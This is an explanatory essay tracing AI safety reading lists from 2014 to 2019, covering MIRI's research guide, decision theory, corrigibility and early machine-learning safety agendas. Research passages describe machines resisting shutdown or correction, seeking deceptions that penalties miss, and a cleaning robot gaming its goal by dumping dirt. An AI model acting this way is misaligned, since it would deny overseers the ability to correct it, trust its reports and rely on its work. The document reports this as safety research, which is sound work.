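# What newcomers to AI safety were told to read, 2014 to 2019, and what it shows about the field's agenda

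## What was AI safety research in 2014, and what can a reading list tell us about it?

AI safety research studies how people can build artificial intelligence that does what they want and causes no serious harm. It is now a small profession. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a headcount on the discussion site LessWrong, estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time positions, about 600 of them technical. In 2014 it was hardly a field at all. Nearly everyone doing work under that name belonged to one of two small institutes, and a newcomer would have had trouble finding a textbook or a university course. Newcomers instead asked people already doing the research what to read. Between 2014 and 2019 several organisations published their answers as study guides, annotated bibliographies, syllabuses and ordered series of posts. These reading lists show what people in the field told others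 to learn, and when.

### Two institutes and a book

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* dates the subject's move into the mainstream from 2013, around the time the Singularity Institute renamed itself MIRI and sold the "Singularity" name. MIRI's researchers worked on a mathematical theory of how a reliable machine would reason, which they wanted to have before anyone built a machine powerful enough to need it. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford University, studied the long-run prospects of civilisation, with AI as one topic among several.

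AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar, estimates that FHI and MIRI spent $1.75 million between them on AI safety in 2014. The work was split about evenly between FHI's "macrostrategy", meaning large questions about where humanity is heading and how to steer, and MIRI's technical agenda, which put little emphasis on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Farquhar counted more than 50 organisations in 2016, spending perhaps $6.6 million. He included only projects that were self-described, or described by insiders, as work on the risk from machines far more capable than people. The field of 2014 looks tiny partly because this definition leaves out work that was arguably AI safety too, such as a computer scientist's proof that a control program could not fail.

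The field was tiny by other measures too. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports that the institute began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher and had four by March 2015. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker then assessing the subject, wrote in its overview *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that very little of the attention to AI risk came from people with real expertise in machine learning.

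Most newcomers first read a book, *Superintelligence*, by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI. It was published on 3 July 2014, according to EA Forum's *Superintelligence (book)*. Bostrom argued that once machines reach roughly human ability, they could quickly go far beyond it, and that the result could be a very powerful agent with the wrong goal. In his best-known illustration, the owners of a factory tell an AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. The harm comes from the AI pursuing exactly the goal it has, not from misunderstanding its instructions.

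MIRI called the book the best available summary of the problem MIRI existed to solve. Open Philanthropy told readers to start with it but declined to endorse all of its arguments. *The AI Safety Landscape* (Peter, 2016) expressed mild disappointment at how little the book changed discussion among people who already cared about the topic, but said it had greatly increased the number willing to express concern in public. This is one observer's impression, though it fits MIRI's account that public attention rose steeply in 2014, mostly through the efforts of others.

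MIRI also ran a reading group for the book on LessWrong. In *Superintelligence reading group*, Katja Grace (2014) invited newcomers and veterans to read about half a chapter a week, starting on 15 September. Each Monday she posted a summary with notes and questions, so that people without the book could join. The series ran to 29 instalments. Someone who finished it would have known why one might worry about advanced AI and what remedies people had proposed, but would have learned little of the mathematics that MIRI's researchers were using.

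Universities did not obviously fill the gap. For *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013), Louie Helm and some of MIRI's interns went through the course catalogues of four leading universities. ("Friendly AI" was MIRI's early term for AI that reliably benefits people.) Helm recommended general courses, and remarked in the comments that universities did not reliably teach much of what he wanted such researchers to learn. Jan Leike's *AI safety syllabus* (2016) warned undergraduates that their university might not offer some of the relevant areas. Neither man surveyed universities systematically, so both could have missed a seminar on AI safety. But they were looking for courses to recommend, and presumably would have listed one on AI safety if they had found it.

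### The other publishers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run organisation in Boston led by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, soon joined MIRI in giving advice. In 2015 Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million to pass on to researchers, and about 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million in total. FLI also circulated an open letter and a document of research priorities. The document is closer to an agenda than to a reading list, but Leike referred doctoral students to it.

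80,000 Hours is a careers-advice charity from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. It published Leike's syllabus in August 2016. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) launched at the University of California, Berkeley, the same month. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, CHAI began with a $5.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy, more than three times what Farquhar thinks the whole field had spent in 2014.

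The AI Alignment Forum is a website for technical discussion. Its beta was announced on 10 July 2018 and it officially launched on 29 October, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, and its founders said one aim was to bring in new researchers.

Some of the same people worked across these organisations. Andrew Critch took leave from MIRI to help launch CHAI and later became CHAI's first research scientist. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, contributed to Leike's syllabus for 80,000 Hours. Agreement between two lists may therefore reflect the views of one circle of colleagues more than two separate judgements.

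### Decision theory, embedded agency and machine learning safety

The lists differ most in the weight they give to three strands of research.

*Decision theory* is the study of how an agent should choose, including cases where others can predict its choice. The textbook rule is to pick the action *a* with the largest value of

Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*),

a sum over all possible outcomes *o*, where U is how good the outcome is and P is how likely it would be if the agent took that action. Most of the difficulty hides in the word "if". Suppose a friend who reads you well will lend you money only if she expects you to repay it. Once the cash is in your pocket, keeping it seems to score higher, since nothing you do now can undo the loan. Yet a person who reasons like that is just the sort she would have refused. Should you repay?

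In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Nate Soares illustrates the puzzle with a few lines of code containing an agent that has three possible actions. The agent returns Two because it believes Two leads to the best outcome, but Two actually leads to the middling outcome and Three to the best. The program is deterministic, so it returns Two every time it runs. An onlooker who wants to call Three the best available action has to ask what would have happened if the program had returned Three. That is a question about a different program, and Soares wrote that no satisfactory theory told us which one.

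*Embedded agency* is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. For example, a traffic app that forecasts a jam on a bridge can make its own forecast wrong, because drivers who see it take the tunnel instead. Standard theories of ideal prediction leave out the problem of what such an app should forecast, because they place the predictor outside the world it observes. In 2014, MIRI's writers called this topic "naturalized induction". "Embedded agency" became the usual label through a later series by MIRI researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, introduced in MIRI (2018), so searching the early lists for that phrase would badly undercount the topic.

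MIRI groups both strands under the heading "agent foundations", together with *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that a person could deduce from what they already know, given enough time. Soares's example is a box containing a machine that drops a ball down one of two chutes. Someone with the complete blueprint may still not know which chute the ball will take, because they have not had time to trace the mechanism.

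*Machine learning safety* is research on making trained systems, especially neural networks, behave as intended. For example, researchers might ask how a car's vision system trained on dry Californian roads will perform in snow, and whether it will flag its guesses as uncertain. Open Philanthropy listed questions of this kind on the advice of two machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, including how to keep performance steady when the context changes and how to get systems to distinguish predictions that are very probably right from those based on confusing data.

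The strands overlap, so sorting a reading by strand often means sorting it by method. Soares's little program is a decision problem about an embedded agent. CHAI's *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* describes a cleaning robot that has some reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot clean while it is off. MIRI's researchers approached that problem through the mathematics of goals, and Berkeley's through what a robot could learn about its owner's wishes.

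### The lists in order

The table gives the main lists. MIRI announced Soares's guide on 6 November 2014 (MIRI, 2014) and released his annotated bibliography three months later (MIRI, 2015). The date for CHAI's bibliography is approximate. The date for Catherine Olsson's guide comes from 80,000 Hours' topic archive, *AI safety technical research*.

| Date | List | Author | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
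| 2013 | *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* | Louie Helm, with MIRI interns | Students who might do research of MIRI's kind |
| September 2014 | *Superintelligence* reading group | Katja Grace, for MIRI | Newcomers and veterans |
| November 2014 | *A Guide to MIRI's Research* | Nate Soares, MIRI | Students hoping to join MIRI; professionals from other fields |
| February 2015 | Annotated bibliography to MIRI's technical agenda | Nate Soares, MIRI | People who had read the agenda's supporting papers |
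| August 2016 | *AI safety syllabus* | Jan Leike, for 80,000 Hours | Undergraduates in mathematics and computer science; people thinking of switching fields |
| About December 2016 | *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* | CHAI | People preparing to research human-compatible AI |
| From October 2018 | *Embedded Agency* | Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, MIRI | People new to MIRI's research |
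| November 2018 | *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* | Catherine Olsson and the 80,000 Hours team | Engineers who want to enter the field |
| March 2019 | New opening to *A Guide to MIRI's Research* | MIRI | Programmers; anyone curious about MIRI's problems |

Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah also began series on the Alignment Forum in the autumn of 2018. Krakovna also kept a list of alignment resources, which has no single date. *Self study*, a directory of courses, says the list helps people get up to speed on the main ideas.

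The dates in the table are for first versions, some of which were later changed. MIRI promised in 2014 to update Soares's guide regularly, but according to a note at the top of the guide by March 2019, it had been only lightly updated since 2015. A reader complained in November 2014 that the guide mentioned no AI book, while the version online today has sections on machine learning and AI. 80,000 Hours later added a line to Leike's syllabus directing readers to CHAI's list instead.

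### What a list is evidence of

A reading list has an author and a date, and its author had to choose among the things a busy student could read. That choice may reflect what the author valued, or equally what they thought outsiders lacked. What newcomers actually learned is a separate question, because the author did not control it.

A reading list can easily omit subjects that its compiler considers important. Helm left off most philosophy and psychology courses, but explained in the comments that he would have recommended plenty of them had most not been so "horribly wrong".

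Soares's *MIRI research guide* (2014) replaced Helm's list and covered much less computer science. When a reader asked whether MIRI had changed its mind, Soares replied in the discussion under the guide that the difference came mostly from the two documents' aims. Helm had gathered whatever seemed useful or somewhat relevant, while Soares wanted only what a person needed to follow MIRI's current work. He said other approaches would be welcome, but "there are currently only three of us". A topic's absence is therefore weak evidence that anyone held it in contempt, though choosing the current work was itself a judgement about what mattered.

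What a list included also depended on its intended reader. In *MIRI's technical agenda*, Soares offered the 2015 bibliography as a companion to papers he had already released, so he could take for granted much that Leike had to explain to undergraduates. Some lists were also meant to recruit researchers. MIRI says the main purpose of its 2014 guide was to attract new researchers and make the material easier for them to learn. For readers who had already studied most of his subjects, Helm's list worked more like a job advertisement than a course. He asked them to write to him, because such people rarely did.

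Economists who use syllabuses as data have had to deal with the same gaps, with far better material. Biasi and Ma (2025), in *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success*, a study that grew out of their earlier paper *The Education-Innovation Gap*, compared some two million American course syllabuses with 20 million academic articles. For each syllabus they computed

100 × (average similarity to recent articles ÷ average similarity to older articles),

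where similarity measures how far two texts share the same specialised terms. In the median field "recent" means about two years before the course and "older" about sixteen. They then checked the score instead of trusting it. Graduate courses scored higher than introductory ones, as they should, and swapping old terms for new ones in a sample of syllabuses pushed the score up.

Biasi and Ma found that the age of the works on a syllabus correlated with the score at only −0.06, because many courses assign a textbook whose date reveals little about what the teacher covers. That is a reason to be wary of judging a list by its titles. The school explained about 0.3% of the variation between syllabuses, while the instructor explained 21% in their Texas sample and 39% in their national one. Scores jumped when a new instructor took over a course. If reading lists are at all similar, some of the change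 between Helm's list and Soares's is due to the change of author, and with only one author per list, we can't separate that from a change of mind at MIRI.

To measure whether students benefited, Biasi and Ma also needed the transcripts and later earnings of about half a million students at seven Texas universities. They relied on the fact that students choosing a course could see last term's syllabus but not the new one, so which students got a revised syllabus was more or less random. A rise of one standard deviation in the score of a student's courses raised the chance of graduating by 4% and earnings in the first three years after graduation by 3%.

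Nobody has systematic records of what people studied from AI safety reading lists. The evidence is scattered, and readers who succeeded are more likely to have left some. When MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired Soares, it mentioned that he had worked through much of its course list in time for a workshop the previous December. Another reader, commenting under the same list, thanked Helm, called it a tremendous amount of reading, admitted to finding books boring "in the age of the internet", and proposed looking things up on Wikipedia and Google.

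## What did MIRI tell newcomers to study, and why did it leave out machine learning?

MIRI's course list included machine learning in January 2013. The guide that replaced the list in November 2014 omitted the subject, which returned a few years later. When MIRI's researchers explained why they had left it out, they gave the period's clearest statement of the view that theory should come first.

### From 22 courses to six problems

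Louie Helm opened *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* by admitting that he had once thought Friendly AI was a programming problem but now thought it was mostly a mathematical one. A colleague added in the comments that the institute wanted to hire great mathematicians rather than great programmers. Even so, nine of the 22 Berkeley courses Helm chose came from computer science or electrical engineering.

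He said students should learn functional programming, a style in which code only turns inputs into an output, because a machine can check such code for errors more easily. He hoped programmers would write the first self-modifying AIs that way. He included quantum computing because the laws of physics determine what any computer could work out efficiently. Machine learning, he said, would give students exact definitions for ideas that are vague in English. He was less hopeful about the standard AI course, and warned that "the princess is in another castle" and that the field's own textbooks contained no general method.

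The list now ends with a suggestion to look into formal epistemology, game theory, decision theory and deep learning as well. Early commenters complained that Helm had left out game theory, and his colleague explained why formal epistemology was missing, so Helm probably added the suggestion later. If so, the first version of MIRI's course list had no course on decision theory, only a book, *Good and Real*, that covers the subject along with paradoxes in physics and mathematics.

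One commenter with a computer science degree had taken none of the courses in numerical analysis, parallel computing, quantum computing, machine learning, AI, functional programming or program verification, and doubted that a researcher needed more than cursory knowledge of most of them. Nate Soares evidently came to agree. His November 2014 guide dropped functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing, parallel computing and machine learning, and kept program verification only in an optional section at the end. The required basics were now set theory, computability and logic, probability, and a textbook on probabilistic models.

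Soares posted the guide on MIRI's website and a copy on LessWrong, and said he would update only the website version. The LessWrong copy is therefore close to the original, and comparing the two shows what he changed.

In the 2014 copy he explained that MIRI was looking for solutions that could use any finite amount of computing power. Nobody could run such a solution, but he thought finding one would teach researchers which questions to ask. He also thought nobody yet knew how to specify a system that would reliably do good, even with unlimited computing power and a solid understanding of intelligence. He could therefore drop much of Helm's list, including efficient algorithms and parallel processors, which matter when a program has to finish running.

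### The six research areas

After the basics, Soares told readers to pick one of six research areas and study it in depth. He covered the same six in both versions, though he renamed two and changed the order.

*Realistic world-models* was listed last in 2014, under the name "naturalized induction", and first in the later version. It covers the part of embedded agency that concerns learning, and starts from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of ideal prediction. Solomonoff's predictor receives a stream of ones and zeros and predicts the next digit using every computer program that could have produced the digits so far, with more weight on simpler programs. But the theory assumes that the predictor is outside the world it predicts. A machine inside the world should consider only worlds that contain it, and no one could say exactly which those are or how to weight them.

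A related difficulty concerns goals. Suppose a machine is meant to make diamond, which its designers have defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The machine then learns nuclear physics, and its new model of the world contains protons and neutrons but nothing labelled "carbon". Soares warned that it might search for "true carbon". In 2014 the introduction to this area was a series of posts by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, and later it was Soares's paper *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*.

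*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A person who has not worked out the trillionth digit of pi would sensibly give each digit a 10% chance, but standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the answer already follows from the definition of pi. Researchers wanted rules for assigning such probabilities. One obstacle was finding a good set of starting probabilities. In their 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and his MIRI colleague Benja Fallenstein reported that Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable set, and that two other researchers had then proved that no program could even approximate it. Newcomers in 2014 began with a 1964 paper by the logician Haim Gaifman, and later ones with *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, by Soares and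 Fallenstein.

*Vingean reflection*, called "tiling agents" in 2014, is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who pointed out how hard it is to predict anything smarter than yourself. A machine that designs a smarter successor cannot check everything the successor would do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It could instead try to argue that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's is too because it is similar. Kurt Gödel's work rules this out for machines that rely on formal proof, since a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Attempts to get round this tended to produce systems that trusted their own reasoning too much and fell into paradox. The 2014 guide recommended *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, though it called the paper a little choppy. The later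 guide starts with *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares.

Corrigibility is a machine's willingness to let its makers correct it. MIRI worked on a toy version of the problem, in which a machine has a shutdown button. The machine must switch off when someone presses the button, and must have no reason to prevent the press or to cause it. If switching off scores worse than carrying on, the machine will try to stop people from pressing the button, and if it scores better, the machine will press the button itself. Soares and Fallenstein argued that penalizing the machine for deceiving people doesn't obviously help, because a clever machine would look for deceptions that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Work on corrigibility was so new that Soares thought a paper or two would bring a reader up to date, starting with *Corrigibility*, which he wrote with Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and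 Stuart Armstrong.

*Value learning* is the problem of getting a machine to learn what people want. Soares imagined training one on scenes of happy people marked "good" and sad people marked "bad". The simplest lesson to draw from these examples is that people like smiling, human-shaped things, so the machine might start building small smiling robots. To avoid this, it needs to notice that its examples never included such a robot, and ask about it. It also needs to know which questions are worth asking, or it will waste time on irrelevant ones, such as whether people still matter when the wind is blowing. The first paper MIRI recommended on the topic in 2014 was Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, and later it was Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*.

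Of the six, value learning is the closest to machine learning. Soares and Fallenstein called inverse reinforcement learning "a good start". In this method, a machine infers a person's goals by watching what they do. Soares wrote in 2014 that value learning was the problem the public mostly had in mind, but that MIRI found it less approachable than several others.

In November 2014, only the corrigibility list opened with a paper by Soares. In the later guide, he wrote or co-wrote the first paper on all six lists. He had said in 2014 that these introductions were coming. Still, a newcomer who arrived a few months later learned each problem first in MIRI's own terms, and papers by Gaifman and Dewey came further down the page.

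Soares finished the set with the annotated bibliography, which MIRI released on 5 February 2015. It used the same six headings and listed the references under each in the order a learner should read them. MIRI added that the headings were "by no means the only six topics" in alignment. When a reader asked whether the wider AI community had noticed, Soares replied in *MIRI's technical agenda* that it was too early to tell, but that FLI's research priorities document cited seven of the eight papers in the series, all except the bibliography.

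### A program that returns Two

Soares introduced decision theory, the sixth area, with the small program described earlier. The program represents a whole universe, including an agent whose model of what each action leads to is wrong about two of the actions. In the 2014 copy he put the same puzzle in words instead, so he must have added the program later.

| Action | Outcome in the agent's model | Outcome in the universe |
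|---|---|---|
| One | Low | Low |
| Two | High | Medium |
| Three | Medium | High |

The agent therefore returns Two and gets Medium, though Three would have given it High.

To say that the agent should have returned Three, we need to know what would happen if it did, and that "if" can be read in several ways. One reading is a conditional probability, where the probability of High given Three is the probability of both divided by the probability of Three. Someone who has read the code knows that the agent will not return Three, so this comes to 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

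The "if" could instead be the one used in formal logic, where "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Then, if the agent does not return Three, it is true that "if the agent returns Three, the universe returns High", but it is also true that "if the agent returns Three, the universe returns Low".

Or we could replace the agent's code in the program with "return Three". The edited universe then returns High, which is the answer we wanted. But Soares noted that we had no theory of which edits are fair. His example is almost too simple to show why this matters, because the universe uses the agent only once and every sensible edit gives the same result. The choice of edit matters more when something else in the universe depends on the same code.

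Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the paper that the later guide recommends first on this subject, used the prisoner's dilemma to show it. Two identical programs must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, edits one program and leaves the other alone. Let *p* be the chance that the other program cooperates. Then cooperating is worth

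2 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p*,

and defecting is worth

3 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1.

Defecting scores 1 more than cooperating whatever *p* is, so both programs defect and get 1 each. But the calculation relied on cases that cannot happen, in which two copies of the same program act differently. If we edit both copies together, each gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

Many philosophers accept the first calculation and think that a rational agent should defect against its own copy. Soares and Fallenstein replied that someone writing a program to play against its copy would be foolish to write one that defects. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge a single act or the procedure that produces it. Judging the procedure seems more useful for people who design machines.

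The argument also works without perfect copies. Suppose the other player matches your choice with probability *q*. Cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*, so cooperating is better whenever *q* is above 75%. Soares and Fallenstein thought a machine's own programmers could easily be such players, since they know its code and might predict it correctly 90% of the time.

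### What updateless decision theory and provability logic were meant to add

In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, an agent edits every copy of the procedure at once, as in the second calculation above. It also chooses a policy, meaning a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation, and sticks to it.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrated policies with the example of a blackmailer who can predict what a rich trading program will do. He can release a virus that will cost the program $150 million unless it pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, a causal reasoner pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus. A program whose policy is never to pay loses nothing, because the blackmailer foresees that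 too and doesn't release the virus.

A clever machine would not necessarily discover this for itself. A causal reasoner would rewrite itself to refuse future blackmail if it got the chance in time. But if the blackmailer already has a copy of its original code and is basing his prediction on that, the machine reasons that nothing it does now can affect the old copy, so it sees no benefit in becoming a refuser. Soares and Fallenstein calculated that in some versions of the case it would pay $49 million to avoid the improvement. They concluded that a machine's designers would have to get its decision theory right at the start, or it might resist having its mistakes corrected. If they were right, this is the best reason for putting decision theory on a safety researcher's reading list, though it depends on future machines reasoning in something like this explicit way.

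Editing all the copies at once requires knowing what counts as a copy. The other player might run the same procedure in a different programming language, or agree with you only 98% of the time. Provability logic, the mathematics of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, offered a way to avoid this problem in games where players can read each other's code. If each player tries to simulate the other, neither finishes, because each simulation contains another. Mihály Bárász and colleagues had players look for proofs instead. For example, a player might cooperate if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two such players meet, Löb's theorem guarantees that each finds the proof, so both cooperate, even if different people wrote them. A player that always defects can't exploit them, because they can't prove that it will cooperate.

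In the guide, Soares said that updateless decision theory was "by no means a solution" and listed its known faults. One arises because, in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. An agent that chooses by proof might prove that Three leads to Low, reject Three for that reason, and so make the statement true. One repair, known as "playing chicken with the universe", has the agent take any action it can prove it will not take. If its logic is consistent, it can then never find such a proof.

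MIRI's researchers kept working on the problem. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would turn out best. They claimed that this does better than the standard theories on Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle much like the one about the friend who lends money only to people she expects to repay her. The decision theory section of Soares's guide still does not list their paper.

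### Why theory came first

Soares and Fallenstein defended this approach most fully in the 2014 agenda. They began with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that trick in a simulation that included only the features its designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein argued that a far more capable system would find stranger tricks, so people would need to understand why it was safe as well as see it pass tests.

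MIRI chose problems that researchers could make progress on at once, that few others were studying, that would help with safety in particular, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. It called program verification "absolutely crucial" but left it out because plenty of people were already working on it. MIRI did not apply this test to machine learning by name, but even more people were working on machine learning in 2014. Leaving out crowded fields makes sense for an institute with three researchers, but less sense for the students Soares was writing for, who may need to know what has been learned in those fields.

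Soares and Fallenstein also made concessions that their critics sometimes missed. They accepted that practice often comes before theory, and that causal reasoning, despite its faults, might be good enough to build a machine smarter than people. They doubted only that anyone could then make such a machine safe. They also granted that their results might help people build more powerful AI in general, which is in some tension with their aim of working specifically on safety.

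Outsiders had doubts about MIRI's strategy before the guide existed. In a meeting transcript published by MIRI (2013), Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, said he often talked with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt about how bad they thought the strategy was. He added that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

### The argument of November 2014

The public argument began when a reader noticed that the new guide had no AI book. Soares answered that it was nice to know what modern AI could do, but that this had little bearing on MIRI's open problems. An anonymous programmer, who claimed to be trying to build a general AI at home in their spare time, found that hard to take seriously. The programmer wrote that the basics should at the very least include the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, because every real AI program takes shortcuts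 to save time, and a safety theory is useless if those shortcuts break its assumptions.

The critic supported this with an analogy from the textbook's early chapters. If a route has *k* steps with *b* choices at each step, searching forwards from the start means checking about *bᵏ* routes. Searching from both ends and meeting in the middle means checking about 2*b*^(*k*/2). With ten choices and six steps, that is 2,000 routes instead of a million. The critic argued that safety researchers should likewise work forwards from theory and backwards from designs that people could build.

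Soares replied that MIRI was still trying to say what "friendly" meant and was not yet searching for a design. This answers the search argument well, because you can only search backwards from a goal you can recognise. It is a weaker answer to the worry about shortcuts, which he put off to a later stage.

He then compared MIRI's work to Claude Shannon's on computer chess. In 1950, he said, Shannon described a procedure that would play perfect chess on an impossibly fast computer, by following every line of play to its end and working back. It took another half century to build the machine that beat Garry Kasparov. Soares argued that MIRI, like Shannon, could do its work without knowing what the programs of its day could do. He did expect such knowledge to become crucial to safety research at some point. In the meantime, MIRI was too small to try every approach. He mentioned that Stuart Russell,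 a Berkeley professor and co-author of the textbook, was exploring some that drew more on modern AI.

Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer on AI risk, took a position between the two. He sympathised with Soares's view that it is hard to know what to look for in real systems before you have a formal description of the goal, but he thought a researcher who never looks at real systems might never find the right description. Shannon at least knew that chess has two players who take turns moving pieces on a board. If he had looked for a way to win any game, including football, tag and twenty questions, he would probably have found nothing useful. Sotala imagined MIRI spending years on a theory of friendliness built around utility functions while practical researchers discovered that utility functions were the wrong way to describe decisions.

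Soares agreed that Shannon had to know the rules of chess, but he thought modern AI was more like the programming languages of 1950, which Shannon could safely ignore. Much of the disagreement depends on that comparison, and neither man could prove his side. Researchers could ignore the techniques of 2014 if future AI was going to work on principles nobody had yet discovered, but they had more reason to learn them if it was going to be a larger version of what people were already training.

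The chess analogy does show that an impractical ideal can be a real discovery. Soares and Fallenstein pointed to Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. Poe was intelligent, but he lacked the idea of a tree of possible moves, which would have answered his argument.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. Shannon could define checkmate, whereas MIRI was still looking for its equivalent. Shannon also worked on the practical side himself. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* explains how a real machine might play a decent game by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the position, which is closer to what Sotala was recommending. The timing was also discouraging, since chess had taken 47 years and Soares told the critic that MIRI had better be on a 20- or 30-year track. His 95% range for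 the arrival of human-level AI ran from 5 to 150 years, with an average of about 50.

The analogy also suggests that people need the theory to build an AI that works, a claim MIRI did not need. Soares said that anyone who tried to write a champion chess program before understanding perfect play would "probably have a bad time". But in the agenda, which came out soon afterwards, he and Fallenstein allowed that people might build a very capable AI without the theory. They worried that it would be unsafe, a danger the analogy doesn't capture because a bad chess program only loses games.

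### What MIRI changed afterwards

Soares made a small concession to the critic, saying he might add the textbook to the optional section, and a commenter soon spotted it near the bottom of the website's version. It has since moved up, and Soares now lists AI among the basics because knowing the modern field is "important to put this work in context". The basics also include statistics and machine learning, with Andrew Ng's online course for practice and a textbook for theory. The statistics entry mentions a machine learning research agenda that MIRI published in 2016, so that entry dates from 2016 or later, and the machine learning entry was probably added at the same time.

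The six research areas hardly changed. In September 2016 MIRI added a note that the guide covered only its agent foundations work, and referred readers interested in the newer agenda to the agenda document itself. Someone who followed the guide in 2017 would have learned some machine learning first, then moved on to the same problems as a reader in early 2015.

In March 2019 MIRI put new advice at the top of its guide. It told people with a background in programming to apply to its workshops or for an engineering job, and said they did not need to know anything about its research first. It told anyone who wanted to understand the research to begin with *Embedded Agency*, the series by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, and to use the old guide for further reading. MIRI suggested Garrabrant's exercises on fixed points for practice. A fixed point is a value that a process leaves unchanged,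 such as a traffic forecast that is still right after drivers have seen it and changed their routes. For mathematics, Garrabrant advised taking the introductory class in every subfield or learning enough to understand all the fixed point theorems.

MIRI added another note in June 2022, saying that it was hiring less and had stopped running the workshops. It recommended several newer guides for people who wanted to contribute, and suggested that anyone with further questions post on LessWrong or write to Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research, a separate organisation.

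## How did machine learning problems enter the lists in 2015 and 2016?

When Soares wrote his guide in November 2014, MIRI was unusual in having a written set of open problems for newcomers to study. People who preferred to work on trained systems mostly had to find their own problems, until four documents from 2015 and 2016 gave them a place to start.

### Two documents of 2015

The first was the research priorities document that FLI circulated with its open letter. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey of FHI and Max Tegmark drafted it, with comments from people as different as Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI. The version of 23 January 2015, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, covers far more than safety. It discusses unemployment, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy before turning to computer science.

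"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) groups technical problems under four headings. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means having the right requirements in the first place. Security covers tampering by outsiders, and control covers whether people can still intervene once the system is running.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" uses a robot vacuum cleaner to explain why verification is not enough. A verification proof has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Suppose ψ is that the robot cleans up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own dirt container, it can satisfy ψ by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again all day. The proof would still be correct, even though the owner wanted a clean floor. Nobody can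 verify that ψ is the right requirement, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark then went through the same four headings again for machines that might one day surpass people at most mental work. In the magazine version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), MIRI's topics come up under three of the headings. Self-modifying machines and the obstacle from Gödel come under verification, and corrigibility under control. Decision theory, embedded agents and logical uncertainty share one paragraph under validity. In the paragraph before it, on machine learning, the three asked how a system's learned version of a human concept would carry over to radically new situations, and said there was little work on that.

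More than 8,000 people signed the open letter supporting these priorities, so MIRI's research now had a small place in a widely backed agenda. The document was less useful as a study guide because it listed its topics as examples, without ranking them, and gave students no starting point.

In June 2015 Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford, published the essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. Krakovna (2016), in *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research*, summed it up as a taxonomy of safety issues that need ordinary engineering and those that need extraordinary engineering. The distinction helps someone choosing a problem, since companies have their own reasons to do the ordinary kind. Steinhardt and Dario Amodei were the two researchers who had advised Open Philanthropy. A year after the essay, they helped write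 the agenda that made machine learning safety easy to recommend.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

That agenda was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, and the others were Steinhardt, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. The paper was about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design.

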